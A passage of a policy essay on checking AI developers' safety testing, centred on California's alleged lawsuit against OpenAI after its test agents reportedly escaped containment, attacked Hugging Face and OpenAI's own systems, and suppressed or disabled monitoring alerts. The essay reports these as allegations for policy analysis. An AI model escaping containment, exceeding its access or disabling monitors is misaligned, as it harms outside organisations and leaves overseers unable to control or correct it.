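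OpenAI's approach has some practical advantages. A developer knows which evaluators can protect its secrets and understand its systems, and it could probably have a contract ready well before a government had licensed anyone. But the developer would still choose and pay its own auditor, an arrangement that worked badly in Gujarat. Paying auditors from a pooled fund would help, and so would having someone else assign them, but the Gujarat experiment changed both together, so it doesn't show how much either would help alone.

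Fathom also argues that verifiers should examine the models themselves, which it compares to a crash test, rather than only confirm that developers do what they claim. This is a sensible way to find out whether a model is dangerous today, but it could leave nobody responsible for checking whether the developer's own tests took place. A verifier that already had access could check the dates of those tests with little extra work, and the final law could require it to do so.

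### What California accuses OpenAI of

On 16 November 2026 California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in San Francisco Superior Court, four months after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. Everything in the California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* is an allegation. The state makes its claims "based on information and belief", a standard legal phrase meaning it thinks they are true but may not yet have direct proof.

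In its complaint, the state says OpenAI assured the public that it ran its experimental tests under strict control and constant oversight, monitored its models robustly, and tested them in secure environments strong enough to contain them. The state calls these statements misleading. It alleges that OpenAI did not follow its own policies and that it deliberately removes or omits safeguards from models during testing, which makes outside containment more important.

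Much of the evidence concerns what OpenAI failed to notice. The state says that in the weeks before the attack, OpenAI "ignored or missed signs" that agents had escaped and were misusing other organisations' resources. OpenAI says it learned it had lost control only after Hugging Face told it about the attack, days later. According to the complaint, OpenAI's agents also attacked the company's own infrastructure and gained administrator-level access to critical systems.

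Headwaters Wire's *California sues OpenAI, alleging its AI agents escaped testing and attacked websites* (2026), an AI-assisted summary of the complaint, says the state accuses OpenAI of not implementing the continuous monitoring that its safety framework, the Preparedness Framework, called for. This allegation is close to the question of whether a developer does the checking it has promised. The Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) adds that Bonta cited OpenAI's own October report that agents working inside the company had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring.

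OpenAI admitted to the attorney general's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. That is more than OpenAI had disclosed publicly or outside researchers had found, according to NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026). But International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* points out that these are cases the company reported, not confirmed cyberattacks. Some may have been trivial, and nobody can tell how many until OpenAI describes them.

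### The two laws behind the suit

California's first claim is under its Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. Fraud under this law is easier to prove than ordinary fraud because the state needs to show only that a statement was likely to deceive the public, not that OpenAI meant to deceive anyone. An executive's honest belief that monitoring was working would therefore be a weaker defence than under SB 53.

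The second claim is that OpenAI's testing is a public nuisance, meaning it harms or endangers a whole community. The state wants the court to order changes and make OpenAI give up any profits from practices the state considers illegal. It also seeks $2,500 from each of the two defendants, OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group, for each violation. If the court counted 80 violations by each defendant, the penalties would total only $400,000. They could be far higher if the court counted each person who received a misleading statement as a separate violation. Even so, the ordered changes would probably matter more to OpenAI than the penalties.

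OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri told NPR that the suit seemed to target his company for a problem all the major AI labs have found. He told the Associated Press that the company had published detailed technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and created a framework for recognising when agents act against instructions. He also said OpenAI had engaged constructively with the attorney general's office and would continue to.

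Anthropic and Meta have reported similar incidents, which may help OpenAI argue that such models are difficult to contain. But those incidents don't rebut the charge that OpenAI described its tests as safer than they were. NPR reports that OpenAI admitted after the attack that it hadn't monitored its agents in ways its own researchers considered important. That admission seems to be one of the state's better pieces of evidence.

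OpenAI still has plausible defences. A framework that says what a company will do is partly a promise, and breaking a promise doesn't prove that it was misleading when the company made it. The state would have a stronger case if OpenAI kept telling people the monitoring was in place after staff knew it was not. The words "ignored or missed" also leave open whether anyone at OpenAI recognised the warning signs, which matters for the state's claim that OpenAI acted knowingly.

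No court has ruled on any of this. The News International's *California Attorney General gives details of lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026) reported that Bonta had defended the suit in his weekly newsletter, the only later development in the press by 23 November.

### What a court can make a company hand over

The state began collecting evidence before it sued. In August, attorneys general from several states told OpenAI to preserve its records of the attack, including materials about the unreleased model involved, according to City & State Pennsylvania (2026). At the end of September, Bonta served an investigative subpoena, a legal demand for information (California Department of Justice, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026).

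The state says OpenAI responded with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages it had sent to outsiders. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* reports that Bonta's office also complained that OpenAI hadn't answered "detailed questions". OpenAI says it has cooperated. If the state is right, even a subpoena doesn't guarantee quick answers, because a company can resist until a judge orders it to comply.

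A lawsuit gives the state more ways to get those answers. Each side can demand documents, send written questions that the other must answer under oath, and question witnesses in person before the trial. Both sides can also demand evidence from outsiders such as Hugging Face or former employees. A witness who knowingly lies about something important commits perjury, and a judge can punish a company for destroying evidence.

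These powers would be especially useful when a developer has skipped a test. If an engineer told Apollo that OpenAI had skipped a test in March, Apollo would struggle to publish the allegation unless OpenAI confirmed it. Someone suing OpenAI over the same test could question the engineer under oath, demand the team's Slack messages from March, and require the company to list every test due that year with its completion date. OpenAI could object to some of these demands, and a judge would rule on the objections.

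California's lawsuit may never examine whether OpenAI ran its scheduled evaluations on time. Lawyers can demand only evidence relevant to the dispute, and this case is mainly about whether OpenAI contained and monitored its tests. Legal advice generally stays private, as it does for METR at Anthropic. Judges can also keep commercially sensitive documents secret, and if the case settles, the public may see very little of what the state obtained.

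A court also can't obtain logs that nobody kept. SB 53's five-year retention rule applies only where a developer redacted a published document, and a general duty to preserve evidence usually begins only when a company can expect a lawsuit. By then, the logs of a routine test that nobody had questioned could already be gone.

### Why lawsuits usually come after harm

A missed safety test seldom has an obvious victim. If a developer skips its March evaluation and nothing goes wrong, customers are unlikely to find out, and a court won't investigate on its own initiative. The attorney general can act without showing that anyone lost money, but he still needs a reason to assign staff to examine one company's records, which in OpenAI's case was an attack on another business.

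To sue under the Unfair Competition Law, private organisations must also show that the conduct cost them money or property. In 2023 the California Supreme Court accepted that an organisation can sometimes meet this requirement by showing that it diverted staff time to respond to an illegal practice. That makes it easier for charities to sue, but they must still connect their spending to something the company did.

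The Irreplaceable Education Fund, Public Citizen and two other non-profit groups have sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX. Their *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) argues that the companies can't reliably control their models and that a court should step in before the harm grows. But it opens with the Hugging Face attack and relies on past incidents, including an alleged attempt to hack a university library and a false report to the Philadelphia police.

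A regulator with a routine right to inspect would not need to wait for such an incident. Bank examiners look at records every year whether or not a bank has failed, and the Commission can already ask a developer for its test dates without proving that anyone was hurt. California could get much of the same benefit by requiring developers to keep a dated list of every test they promised and every test they completed, and to show it to the state on request.
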